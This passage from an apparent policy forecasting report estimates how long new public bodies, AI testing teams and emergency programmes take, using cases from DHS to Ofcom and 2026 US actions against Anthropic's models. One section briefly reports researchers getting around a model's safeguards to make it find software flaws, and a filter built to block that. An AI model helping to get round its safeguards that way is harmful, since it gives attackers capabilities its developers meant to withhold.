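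The starting point matters as much. Sentinel was 69% late against its first plan and 41% late against the November 2009 schedule, which allowed 54 months. The final phase, under the FBI's own management, took 22 months instead of 12, which is 83% late. All three figures are correct, but the average of a dataset that mixes them means very little. The IT study measures from the final business case, a later stage than HM Treasury's uplift uses, so it probably understates overruns measured from an announcement by even more than the uplift does.

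Alarming statistics are good for people who sell advice about risk, and Flyvbjerg has consulted on more than a hundred projects of at least $1 billion, according to his publisher. Some of the firms that supplied data were consultancies or software suppliers, which had a reason to look competent. This is less worrying for the IT study, because roughly half its projects came from government files that anyone can request, and the researchers found no significant difference in overruns between those and the companies' projects. The study also found that the median project landed exactly on budget, which is not a result that would alarm clients. The headline figures from the 16,000 projects are harder to check and deserve less weight. Taking Flyvbjerg's advice doesn't guarantee that costs stay under control either. The Economist notes that his team helped to assess the risks of HS2, the British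 high-speed railway whose costs have since doubled.

### Why some projects run so late

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the long tail comes from links between the parts of a system. They simulated systems of 300 parts, in which about half had no links, most of the others had one to five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs they made one random part go over budget and let the overrun spread to every part linked to it, and on through their links. The total costs had a power-law tail. So links could explain the pattern, but the researchers chose to include the two heavily linked parts and have not tested the explanation on real projects.

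Replacing an old system involves many such links to other systems, because the replacement has to work with everything that used the original. HealthCare.gov was new, but it had to check applicants' details against the records of several other agencies.

The FBI's record gives mixed support to the common view that projects fail because officials fix specifications too early. Auditors found that design changes contributed to the failure of Virtual Case File, and Justice Department OIG's *Sentinel Audit II* repeated the inspector general's advice to freeze critical requirements before signing another contract. Yet Sentinel stalled under a four-phase contract and recovered when the FBI switched to short cycles of work, with room to change course between them. Taken together, this evidence probably means that a few core requirements should stay fixed while users try out the rest in pieces. Even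 with short cycles, the FBI's schedule was too optimistic, and the last phase took almost twice as long as promised.

Single large contracts hurt the FBI twice, because replacing the contractor meant stopping the project. HealthCare.gov had dozens of contractors and also failed, because nobody had a firm grasp of how the pieces fitted together. In all these cases, the government customer couldn't judge or direct the work. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) likewise traces federal IT failures to weak planning, poorly defined requirements and ineffective oversight.

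The evidence on leadership turnover is the thinnest, and some of it suggests that turnover does not always hurt a project. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* credits much of Sentinel's recovery to a newcomer, FBI chief information officer Chad Fulgham, who took control of the project from Lockheed Martin. He left in April 2012, and the system reached its users less than three months later.

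### Testing teams and data centres

An AI testing team avoids most of this. It buys little beyond laptops and computing time, has no old system to replace, and can rewrite a test in a week if the first version is poor. Its main components are people, who depend little on one another. If one recruit drops out, the others can still work, and a dozen staff can publish a first test while the remaining posts are empty. Its risk comes from the few things that affect every post, such as security vetting, pay rules and the companies' permission to test their models. A delay in any of them holds up the whole team, like the simulated part with 75 links. A skills shortage could also affect the whole team. The Australian Government lists skills shortages among the common reasons for low confidence in its digital projects in 2026, and 85% of its agencies named digital and ICT skills as a major gap. A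 change of leader also matters more in a team of thirty than in a programme with thousands of contractors.

The IT data are therefore a poor reference class for a testing team. New public bodies are a better one, because they too have to recruit staff before they can start work. The IT data would still be relevant to a team or regulator that ordered custom software to manage its cases, because that would be a small version of the FBI's project.

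A data centre fits the class much better, because its main parts depend on one another. The government usually buys the main equipment in one large contract and has to specify chips that may be a generation old by the time they arrive. The electricity grid is comparable to the old system, since the builders have to connect to it and can't redesign it. But racks of computers are largely identical, so a fault in one doesn't necessarily spread to the others, and an operator can open part of the machine while the rest is still on order. The duration column in the table above is still a warning for any data centre that has already taken twice as long as planned.

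## Take base rates from new agencies and regulators

Governments have set up many regulators and research agencies outside AI, and seven recent cases have public dates for most of the milestones.

Three of the cases are American federal bodies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) merged 22 existing agencies after the September 11 attacks, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds risky medical research. The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces that state's privacy law. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky science, and the Digital Markets Unit, a team inside the competition authority, oversees the largest technology firms. The last case is Ofcom, the British broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which took on regulating online safety.

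| Body | Announced | Legal basis | Funded | Led | Staffed | First output | First binding order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Jun 2002 | Nov 2002 | Nov 2002 | Jan 2003 | Mar 2003 | – | inherited |
| CFPB | Jun 2009 | Jul 2010 | by Jun 2011 | Jan 2012 | 889 by Jun 2012 | Jul 2011 | Jul 2012 |
| Ofcom (online safety) | Apr 2019 | Oct 2023 | – | already in post | – | Dec 2024 | Oct 2025 |
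| ARIA | Mar 2020 | Feb 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jul 2022 | 37 by Mar 2024 | Jan 2024 | – |
| California agency | – | Nov 2020 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2021 | – | Mar 2023 | Nov 2024 |
| Digital Markets Unit | Nov 2020 | May 2024 | – | Apr 2021 | – | Dec 2024 | after Jan 2026 |
| ARPA-H | Apr 2021 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 | Sep 2022 | 118 by Jul 2024 | Mar 2023 | – |

A dash means the milestone does not apply or has no clear date. Staffing has the most gaps because governments publish headcounts much more often than the date a body reached its planned size.

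Some of the other start dates depend on which event counts as the announcement. In March 2020 the British chancellor promised at least £800 million for a new research funder, but ministers did not name it ARIA until February 2021. Barack Obama announced his financial reforms on 17 June 2009, according to the White House's *President Obama Announces Financial Regulation Reform* (2009), and named the proposed consumer agency in a radio address three days later. The start date for DHS could be well before George W. Bush's proposal of 6 June 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security*, a senator had introduced his own version months earlier, and a White House group had been drafting Bush's plan since April. California's agency has no government announcement date because privacy campaigners put it on the ballot and voters approved it.

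### Three intervals

The seven milestones do not include an opening day, but one helps divide the wait into stages. Here, a regulator opens on the day its main powers come into force, and any other body opens on the day it formally starts. The CFPB opened on 21 July 2011, DHS on 24 January 2003, and ARIA on 25 January 2023, the day before the UK government announced it in *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established*. The next table gives the intervals in months.

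| Body | Announcement to legal basis | Legal basis to opening | Opening to first binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | 6 | 2 | inherited |
| ARPA-H | 11 | 2 | – |
| CFPB | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| ARIA | 23 | 11 | – |
| Digital Markets Unit | 42 | 7 | over 12 |
| Ofcom | 55 | 17 | 7 |
| California agency | – | 32 | 16 |
| **Median** | **13** | **11** | **12** |
| **Range** | **6–55** | **2–32** | **7–16** |

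The medians are Kaplan-Meier estimates, and the Digital Markets Unit counts as an unfinished case in the last column. The competition authority designated Google under the new rules in October 2025, but in late January 2026 it was still consulting on the first requirements that would make Google change how its search engine works.

The four regulators took 37 months (the CFPB), 48 (California, counted from the vote), more than 62 (the Digital Markets Unit) and 78 (Ofcom) to get from announcement to first order, so the median is 48. Adding up the medians for the three stages gives only 36 months, because DHS and ARPA-H, which got through the early stages fastest, had no new powers over companies to fight about. Among the three regulators that ministers or presidents announced, the median wait for a law was 42 months, not 13. Forecasts for a new regulator should use only the regulators' figures,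 even though there are very few of them.

Six or seven cases are too few to give a stable median. The median wait for a law is 13 months, but it falls to 12 if ARIA's wait is counted from February 2021, when the agency got its name. It rises to 23 if the class includes the regulator for auditors that British ministers promised in March 2019. By the end of 2025, 81 months later, they had still not introduced a bill to create it, so it counts as an unfinished case.

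That missing regulator points to the table's larger weakness, which is that it includes only bodies that exist. The three American federal laws took 6, 11 and 13 months, while the three British ones took 23, 42 and 55. Part of the reason may be that Congress is likely to cooperate with a president for only a short period, and a proposal that misses it usually fails, so it never appears in the table. A British government with a majority can still pass a law years after promising it. If so, the American figures leave out most of the failures.

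### Legislation

Most of the British delay happened before Parliament had a bill to debate. Ministers promised the Digital Markets Unit its powers in November 2020 but didn't introduce the bill until April 2023, 29 months later. Parliament then took 13 months. The online safety law went through four prime ministers, spending 35 months as a white paper, a consultation and a draft, then 19 months in Parliament. The delays were partly due to scarce slots in the legislative programme, but ministers also used the time to work out what they wanted, and they changed their minds on online safety. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal from whether a bill exists yet.

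A side issue can delay even a popular bill. The House of Representatives passed the DHS bill in under six weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate took longer because of party manoeuvring and a dispute over the job protections and bargaining rights of the new department's staff. Congress settled the matter only after the November elections.

Congress can get a new agency set up before passing its full founding law. *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (Sekar and Gallo, 2023) describes how Congress gave the agency $1 billion and some special hiring powers in a March 2022 spending law, while the two chambers were still arguing about whether it should sit inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. The health secretary put it there and set it up in May. Congress passed the full founding law in December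 and kept the agency in NIH. This worked because ARPA-H only gives out money. Congress would be much less likely to give a regulator new powers over companies in a few lines of a budget.

### Appointments

An agency can open on time and still be unable to use all its powers because it has no director. The July 2010 law that created the CFPB called for a director nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Until one took office, the Treasury secretary could run the functions that the bureau took over from older regulators, but not most of the new ones. According to the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), the secretary could not ban unfair or deceptive practices under the new law, or supervise lenders that were not banks.

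The bureau had no director on opening day. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray more than five months later, on 4 January 2012, using a power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. The bureau started supervising non-bank lenders that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Actions Taken by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Its first public enforcement action came on 18 July 2012, about six months after Cordray's appointment, when it ordered the bank Capital One to refund about $140 million to customers and pay a $25 million penalty. That case was about deceptive marketing, so it probably also had to wait for a director.

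The shortcut was also legally risky. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that appointments Obama had made to the federal labour board on the same day as Cordray's, using the same power, were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, and he had formally re-approved his earlier actions.

DHS filled its top job quickly. Bush chose Tom Ridge, who already ran the White House office for homeland security, and the Senate confirmed him 94 to 0, fifteen days after receiving the nomination. Ministers named a chief executive for ARIA in February 2022, but he withdrew before starting, and they announced his replacement, Ilan Gur, in July. California's agency got an executive director eleven months after the vote that created it.

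### Hiring and pay

A law can transfer functions to a new agency on a fixed date, but the staff who carry them out may decline to move. Three weeks before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) opened, it had offered jobs to 349 employees of older regulators. Of these, 172 had accepted, and some of the rest had yet to answer. It had also filled only 19 of its 35 posts at assistant director level. A year later it had 889 staff, against a plan for more than 1,200 by the end of 2012. The CFPB grew quickly compared with the other cases, but it had unusual advantages. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not depend on Congress's annual budget, and it could match the pay scales of the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator.

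ARPA-H hired more slowly even though Congress had freed it from many of the normal rules. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024) counted 118 staff in July 2024, 27 months after the first one joined, or a little over four a month. The law allows 210 without further notice to Congress, and ARPA-H planned to reach 205 by September 2026. Its most important staff are the programme managers, who choose which research to fund. Candidates for that job go through two to three months of interviews, in which they defend their ideas to a panel of scientists. The interviews alone take about as long as the average federal agency's whole hiring process. Although the director could set salaries up to the level of the president's, officials complained that private firms paid better, and an AI institute has to compete with richer employers than a medical research agency does.

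ARPA-H had only 15 programme managers by July 2024, and hiring them set the pace for everything else because they design the programmes. In October 2022, consultants writing for a professional society expected the first grants in March 2023 if hiring went well (HFES, *The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health is Established*, 2022). According to ARPA-H's *News Archive*, the agency launched its first programme, on joint repair, in May 2023 and announced projects in August, about ten months after the forecast rather than the expected five.

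ARIA works in the same way and had the same bottleneck. Its director-level scientists arrived in October 2023, and its first call for research proposals followed in January 2024. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024), ARIA spent £8.6 million in its first 14 months, out of about £800 million for five years. The report says spending would differ from the original plan because ARIA started later than expected.

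### Rules, consultation and lawsuits

Most regulators must write detailed rules before companies have to obey the general ones. Ofcom published its first draft codes two weeks after the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023. It consulted on them, rewrote them and issued the final versions in December 2024. Companies then had three months to assess their risks. The whole process took 17 months, even though Ofcom had spent years preparing.

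The CFPB could not issue rules before it opened. ThinkAdvisor's *Inspectors General of Treasury, Fed, Release Report to Rep. Spencer Bachus* (2011) reports that Treasury officials considered publishing early notices, which ask the public for information without proposing a rule. Some rules could start sooner because another regulator could begin writing them. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in April 2011 to make mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay. The CFPB then took it over, reopened the consultation in May 2012 and finished in January 2013, days before the legal deadline. Lenders had to comply a year later, in the 42nd month after the law passed. This is not unusually slow. In 2009 GAO traced 16 American rules from start to finish and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen.

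Statutory deadlines help, but agencies miss them. California's agency was supposed to finish its main regulations by July 2022 and did so in March 2023. The state's chamber of commerce then sued, arguing that companies had lost the year they were meant to have to prepare. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement could begin, a judge barred the agency from enforcing the new regulations until March 2024. An appeal court overturned that ruling in February 2024, so the suit delayed enforcement of the new regulations by more than seven months. The agency could still enforce older parts of the law during that time, but it did not issue its first fines until November 2024, when it fined two firms that trade in personal data.

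Consultation and lawsuits are more closely linked than a list of steps suggests. A regulator consults partly so that judges will uphold its decisions, so rushing consultation can lengthen the whole process if a court overturns the result.

### A new body, a new unit or new duties

Governments can set up a capability by creating a separate body in law, starting a team inside an existing organisation, or giving an existing regulator another job. ARIA and ARPA-H allow a good comparison of the first two routes, because both copied DARPA, the American military research agency, and both only hand out money. ARPA-H, inside NIH, put out its first call for proposals 12 months after it got its legal basis and 23 months after its announcement. ARIA, a separate body, took 23 months from its legal basis and 46 months from its announcement. Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, credited NIH with handling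 its computers and security background checks while her team recruited scientists. ARIA received no assets from its parent department and spent over a year choosing its own suppliers, one after another, for basics such as legal advice, procurement software and recruitment. The US and UK also differ in other ways, and two cases can't separate those differences from the effect of the route. But the 11-month difference in time from legal basis to first call looks about right for the work a host can do for a new body.

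A host can also hinder the agency it houses. GAO reported that the American agency for health emergencies was building its own hiring office because it was unhappy with the same health department's hiring service, including its cost. Members of Congress worried that NIH's cautious culture would spread to ARPA-H. The law therefore bars ARPA-H from NIH's campus and, with some exceptions, from hiring anyone who worked at NIH in the previous three years. These protections are reasonable, but the hiring rule shrinks an already small pool of recruits.

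The Digital Markets Unit shows that a unit can open long before it gets the powers it needs. The competition authority launched it in April 2021, within five months of the announcement, with existing staff and an acting head. For the next 45 months it could study markets and advise ministers, but it had none of the special powers it was created to use.

Giving the job to an existing regulator saves time only after the law has passed. Ofcom already had a chief executive, pay scales, lawyers, offices and a record of defending its decisions in court, and it hired hundreds of people for online safety before the act. It issued its first fine under the act, £20,000 for the message board 4chan, seven months after the first duties took effect, the shortest wait in the last column of the table. That fine was for ignoring requests for information, though, which is much easier to prove than a failure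 to protect users. Ofcom also took longer overall than any other regulator that finished, because using an existing body did not shorten the 55 months that ministers and Parliament needed.

A separate statutory body is slower to open, but it may be harder to close. Parliament barred ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years after its act passed. The CFPB's protection was weaker than its founders hoped. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered staff to stop work and tried to cut most of the workforce. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed OIG report outlines Trump administration efforts to scale back CFPB* (2026) summarises an inspector general's finding that the bureau could not for a time carry out some of its legal duties, and that the staff cuts had limited effect because courts paused them. A team without a statute would have had few legal grounds to challenge such cuts.

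### Mergers

DHS is the least useful case in the table for forecasting a new AI body, although it looks like the fastest, at under eight months from announcement to opening. Political urgency helped, but Congress also had to create little from scratch. On 1 March 2003 more than 170,000 people from over 20 agencies, including the year-old Transportation Security Administration, moved into DHS and mostly kept doing the same jobs under the same laws. The stopgap budget let the new secretary move up to $500 million among the agencies.

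The slow part came afterwards. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, told Congress that the department's computing and financial management were still on the list 22 years later. The Institute for Government estimates that a new British department costs about £15 million in its first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. The lost productivity appears in no budget, and for an AI body it would fall in the months when ministers most want results. Merging three small AI teams into one agency gives a government an early opening date, but it may well delay the next test result.

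### Independent in law, slow in practice

The regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, started with almost every advantage that a new body usually lacks. Each member state already had a data protection authority. The law required governments to keep these authorities fully independent and give them enough money and staff, allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and left two years for preparation before it took effect on 25 May 2018.

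That day Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, and his organisation filed complaints about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all making similar arguments about forced consent. The French authority handled the Google complaint and fined the company €50 million in January 2019, after 8 months. The GDPR normally sends a cross-border case to the authority of the country where the company has its main European base, so the complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland. The Irish authority announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, after 55 months.

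Lack of money was part of the problem. The Irish authority asked its government for €5.9 million in extra funding for 2020 and received €1.6 million. It was legally independent in its decisions, but ministers decided how many investigators it could employ, as they will for most national authorities under the EU AI Act. It also had an unusually heavy workload because many of the largest technology companies had their European headquarters in Ireland.

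The procedure explains the rest, and more money would not have fixed it. The Irish authority had to circulate draft decisions to the other national authorities, any of which could object. In the Facebook case it first proposed a fine of €28–36 million, but other authorities thought this far too low, and a board of all the regulators forced it to raise the amount. Its first decision against a big technology company, a €450,000 fine for Twitter in December 2020, spent about seven months in this process. Critics took the small fines as evidence that Ireland did not want to punish companies it had worked hard to attract. Its defenders could answer that it was applying an untested law against opponents who would appeal everything. The record fits both views. The authority was slow to start but not permanently weak, and by May 2023 it had fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion.

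Adding the Irish authority to the four regulators in the table, with 31 months from opening to the Twitter fine, raises the median wait for a first order from 12 months to 16. The median would also be 16 if the wait ended with the authority's first GDPR fine of any kind, in May 2020, but that would be a different kind of milestone because the €75,000 fine was against the Irish state's own child protection agency.

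## Judge how much an emergency speeds things up

Apart from the Department of Homeland Security, the agencies above came out of ordinary politics. A government might move much faster just after an AI disaster. People who expect this usually cite the Second World War, the months after the September 11 attacks and the pandemic vaccines. Governments did move fast in all three cases, but an emergency speeds up some milestones far more than others, and several less famous emergency programmes spent as freely and missed their goals.

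### Four fast programmes

| Programme | Start | Result | Months | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Jun 1942, Roosevelt approves the army's building plans | Jul 1945, first bomb test | 37 | about $2 billion |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Nov 2001, law signed | Nov 2002, federal screeners at nearly all airports | 12 | about $740 million for recruitment alone |
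| UK Vaccine Taskforce | Apr 2020, announced | Dec 2020, first dose outside a trial | 8 | £2.9 billion in vaccine contracts |
| Operation Warp Speed (US vaccines) | May 2020, announced | Dec 2020, first vaccine authorised | 7 | about $10 billion at launch, later $18 billion |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret, so it has no public commitment to count from. Counting from late 1939, when the American government began paying for some research, would nearly double the 37 months.

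All four programmes had a goal they could clearly meet or miss. Congress required TSA by law to have federal employees screening passengers at every commercial airport within a year. TSA did so at all but five of 429 airports, and those five kept private screeners as a deliberate trial. Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021.

Governments also paid before they knew what would work. The army built plants for several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would succeed. In December 1942 its planners had itemised costs of about half a billion dollars, a quarter of the final bill. Warp Speed backed six vaccines and paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still running. Three of the six had been authorised by the end of February 2021. A drug company spending its own money would normally wait for the trial results before making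 hundreds of millions of doses. Much emergency spending goes on overlapping work like this, some of which turns out to be useless.

Much of the science and industry already existed. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and a British committee had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Vaccine researchers had spent years on MERS, a related coronavirus, and had learned how to hold its spike protein in the right shape. Private firms were already screening airport passengers with known procedures and equipment when TSA took over. The Manhattan Project had the least to build on, since nobody had produced its materials in quantity, and it took three times as long as any of the others.

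Three of the programmes had leaders who reported at or near the top of government. General Leslie Groves answered to the secretary of war and a small committee, and Kate Bingham, the venture capitalist who ran the British taskforce, reported to the prime minister. Warp Speed's two chiefs answered to cabinet secretaries, and the White House followed their work closely. The head of TSA ranked below the transport secretary, and the administration replaced him in July 2002, four months before the deadline, which the agency still met.

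Finally, all four worked under relaxed rules. Congress let TSA set its own employment terms for screeners and skip the usual federal purchasing law. Groves obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials, and American health officials used flexible contracts that avoided much of the normal procedure.

### What the speed cost

TSA hired more than 50,000 screeners by the end of 2002, nearly 4,000 a month, while ARPA-H hired about four a month. But screeners needed only about 40 hours of classroom training and 60 on the job, whereas ARPA-H was looking for scientists who could design a research programme. The cost of TSA's recruitment contract rose from $104 million to about $740 million in less than a year. In 2003 the agency dismissed more than a thousand screeners after background checks it had not finished before they started work. A year later, the inspector general of Homeland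 Security told Congress that federal and private screeners did about equally badly in covert tests. TSA reached the "staffed" milestone on time, but it's much less clear when airport security improved.

Warp Speed missed its goal of distributing 300 million doses by the end of January 2021. The government had distributed about 50 million by then, and it reached 300 million around the end of April. A plan of eight and a half months took eleven and a half, an overrun of about 35%. That is less than the 54% HM Treasury uses for equipment and IT, but the planning fallacy evidently still applies in an emergency, even to a programme that most people rightly count as a triumph.

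### Emergency programmes that disappointed

Britain's Test and Trace service, which tested people in England for Covid and traced their contacts, started in May 2020, the same month as Warp Speed. It had a budget of £37 billion over two years. Its head, Dido Harding, reported to the prime minister, and officials awarded most of its early contracts, by value, without competition. It therefore matched the vaccine programmes on money, access to political leaders and relaxed rules. In October 2021 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that it had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of infection.

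The service did hit some of its targets. Ministers said that by the end of October 2020 it could process 500,000 tests a day, as they had promised. But that target measured laboratory capacity, and the service's purpose was to keep infected people away from others. Government scientists thought tracers needed to reach about 80% of contacts quickly, but in October tracers were reaching about 60%. Tracing also works only if people then stay at home, and in surveys that year fewer than one in five people with symptoms said they had fully isolated.

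Its builders also made less use of existing services. Local public health teams had traced contacts for decades, but the government hired contractors to set up a national network of call centres alongside them. It staffed the service within weeks, long before it knew how to give the staff useful work. Auditors found that in June the call handlers were working for about 1% of their paid hours.

An emergency can also end before the programme delivers. After the Iranian revolution pushed up oil prices, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to make fuel from coal and shale. It had billions of dollars and a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices fell, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986 with production far below the target.

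Lists of what successful crash programmes had in common are misleading because they leave out the programmes that failed. Suppose governments run twenty emergency programmes and five reach their goals. All five had early money and a leader with access to the top of government, but so did nine of the fifteen failures. Then 5 of the 14 programmes with both features succeeded, or 36%, against 25% overall. The features help, but a new programme with both would still probably fail. The same problem affects the Manhattan Project, which people remember partly because it worked. Germany began research on a bomb in 1939, with some of the best physicists in the world, and never got a reactor to run.

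Judging by Test and Trace, money, access and relaxed rules are not enough. Unlike Test and Trace, the vaccine programmes had a goal that measured the result people needed, and their main components already existed and didn't depend on the cooperation of millions of strangers. These differences are a sensible place to look first, though six or seven cases can't prove that they matter.

### Export controls in three days

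How fast a government acts can depend heavily on its existing powers, as the fastest binding action any government has taken against an AI company shows. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on cyber defence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic reported that an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality, it switched both off for everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

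The Commerce Department acted through an institution it already had. Its export control bureau had lawyers, licence procedures and penalties in place, and Congress had passed the main law in 2018. A forecaster could record the department's action as a first use of a binding power three days after the model's launch, against a median of 48 months for the four new regulators, but that would compare an existing institution with new ones.

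The department had to stretch that law to cover AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of its published opinions held that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme that lacked plausible backing in statute. The export order had at least an arguable legal basis, and it lasted only 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take.

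The government could stop a model in three days, but it took more than two weeks to assess whether the model should stay off the market. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account deserves some caution. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The department withdrew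 the controls on 30 June.

An informal approval system developed at about the same time. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday reported, and had ruled out any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad release. Officials finished the written framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one president can now decide in secret which models reach the public.

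So officials were in effect approving a release about five weeks after the order, which is very fast. They had a head start, because Anthropic had been helping them with the policy since April and had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The framework itself is hard to judge as a milestone, because outsiders can't check an unpublished document and companies can't plan around it. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led a letter asking the president to publish the framework, and it was still secret when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who could read it.

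### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

| Step | Date | Position on 6 December 2026 |
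|---|---|---|
| Companies sign the accord | 29 Sep 2026 | Done, with no deadlines |
| President announces the task force | 4 Oct 2026 | Done |
| Task force adopts its charter and commissions a risk report from the president's science advisers | 15 Oct 2026 | Done |
| Companies agree deadlines | 3 Dec 2026 | Done |
| Each company has an internal safety team, an external auditor and a plan for technical controls | 31 Dec 2026 | Due |
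| Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 Jan 2027 | Due |
| An independent committee of each company's board reviews compliance | 31 Jan 2027 | An aim only |
| Task force reports on risks and the government's role | Feb 2027 | Due |
| Auditors finish their work | none | No deadline |

The first four rows record announcements and meetings, which happened quickly because the task force is a committee of people who already held office. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It therefore reached the "led" milestone on the day it was announced. A charter doesn't meet the minimum standard for a first output, so the earliest candidate is the task force's report. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the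 start of the 120-day window to the October meeting, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. An overrun like Warp Speed's would delay it to late March.

The companies have to deliver most of the rest. They promised to hire auditors by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards for controls are due, so the first auditors may have little to measure against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. If all six companies announce an auditor on 31 December, they will have met the deadline, but outsiders will know nothing new about whether their models are safe. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries the Reuters report, describes a further promise of controls to stop models from accessing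 digital systems in unexpected ways. Those controls would be much more useful than announcing an auditor. The companies have promised to announce by 31 December a process for putting them into practice, and to have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January.

### Adjust the base rate

An emergency estimate should start from the usual time for each milestone and shorten those times one by one. The fast cases show how large the speedup can be, but they overstate what to expect because they are the ones that succeeded. One simple correction is to take the square root of the speedup, so if a past programme went four times as fast as usual, the next one would be expected to go twice as fast.

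President Bush proposed a larger federal role in airport screening on 27 September 2001 and signed the TSA law less than two months later. The other emergency law, on Homeland Security, took six months. The two ordinary laws, behind the American health research agency and the consumer finance bureau, took 11 and 13 months. On average (averaging the logarithms, as before), the emergency laws took about 27% as long as the ordinary ones. The square root of 0.27 is 0.52, or roughly half.

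The same calculation can be done for first outputs. The two vaccine programmes took seven and eight months from announcement, while ARPA-H and ARIA took 23 and 46 months to issue their first calls for proposals. The ratio is 0.23 and its square root is 0.48, again about half. The comparison is crude because a vaccine is much harder to produce than a call for proposals, but the vaccine programmes could draw on existing research and factories.

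| Milestone | Multiply the ordinary wait by | When this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and funding | 0.5 | The emergency has already happened, and the law is drafted or short |
| Leader in post | 0.5 | Ministers can appoint someone without a long confirmation |
| Staffed, with jobs people can learn in weeks | 0.5 | The body can ignore normal hiring rules |
| Staffed, with specialists | 1 | Always, unless other bodies lend them |
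| First output | 0.5 | The main components exist and the goal measures the result |
| First order under new powers, counted from opening | 1 | Always |

Having a bill already drafted can save even more time than the table shows. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Officials had prepared much of the text years earlier for a flu pandemic.

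The time estimate for hiring specialists stays the same in an emergency because ARPA-H was exempt from many of the normal rules and still hired slowly. The Manhattan Project recruited specialists quickly, but universities released their physicists for war work and the army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to the laboratories. AI companies would have their own reasons to keep their staff. The estimated wait for a regulator's first order also stays the same, because a regulator in a hurry still has to write rules that will survive in court.

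If a government promises a new AI regulator after a serious accident, a forecaster can start from the three regulators that ministers or presidents announced. Their median waits were 42 months for a law, 12 more to open and 12 more to a first order, or roughly 66 in all (medians don't strictly add up). If the accident halves the wait for the law, the total is 21 + 12 + 12 = 45 months, which is almost two years shorter but still nearly four years. If an existing regulator already has a power that fits, the Commerce Department's order is a better comparison. In that case, the forecaster should expect an order within days or weeks, with a high risk that it is too broad or doesn't last.

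The multipliers should apply only to the 10th and 50th percentiles of a forecast, not the 90th, because public alarm can fade while a body is still hiring, as it did for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The body then finishes at the ordinary pace or not at all.

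## Forecast an AI safety institute

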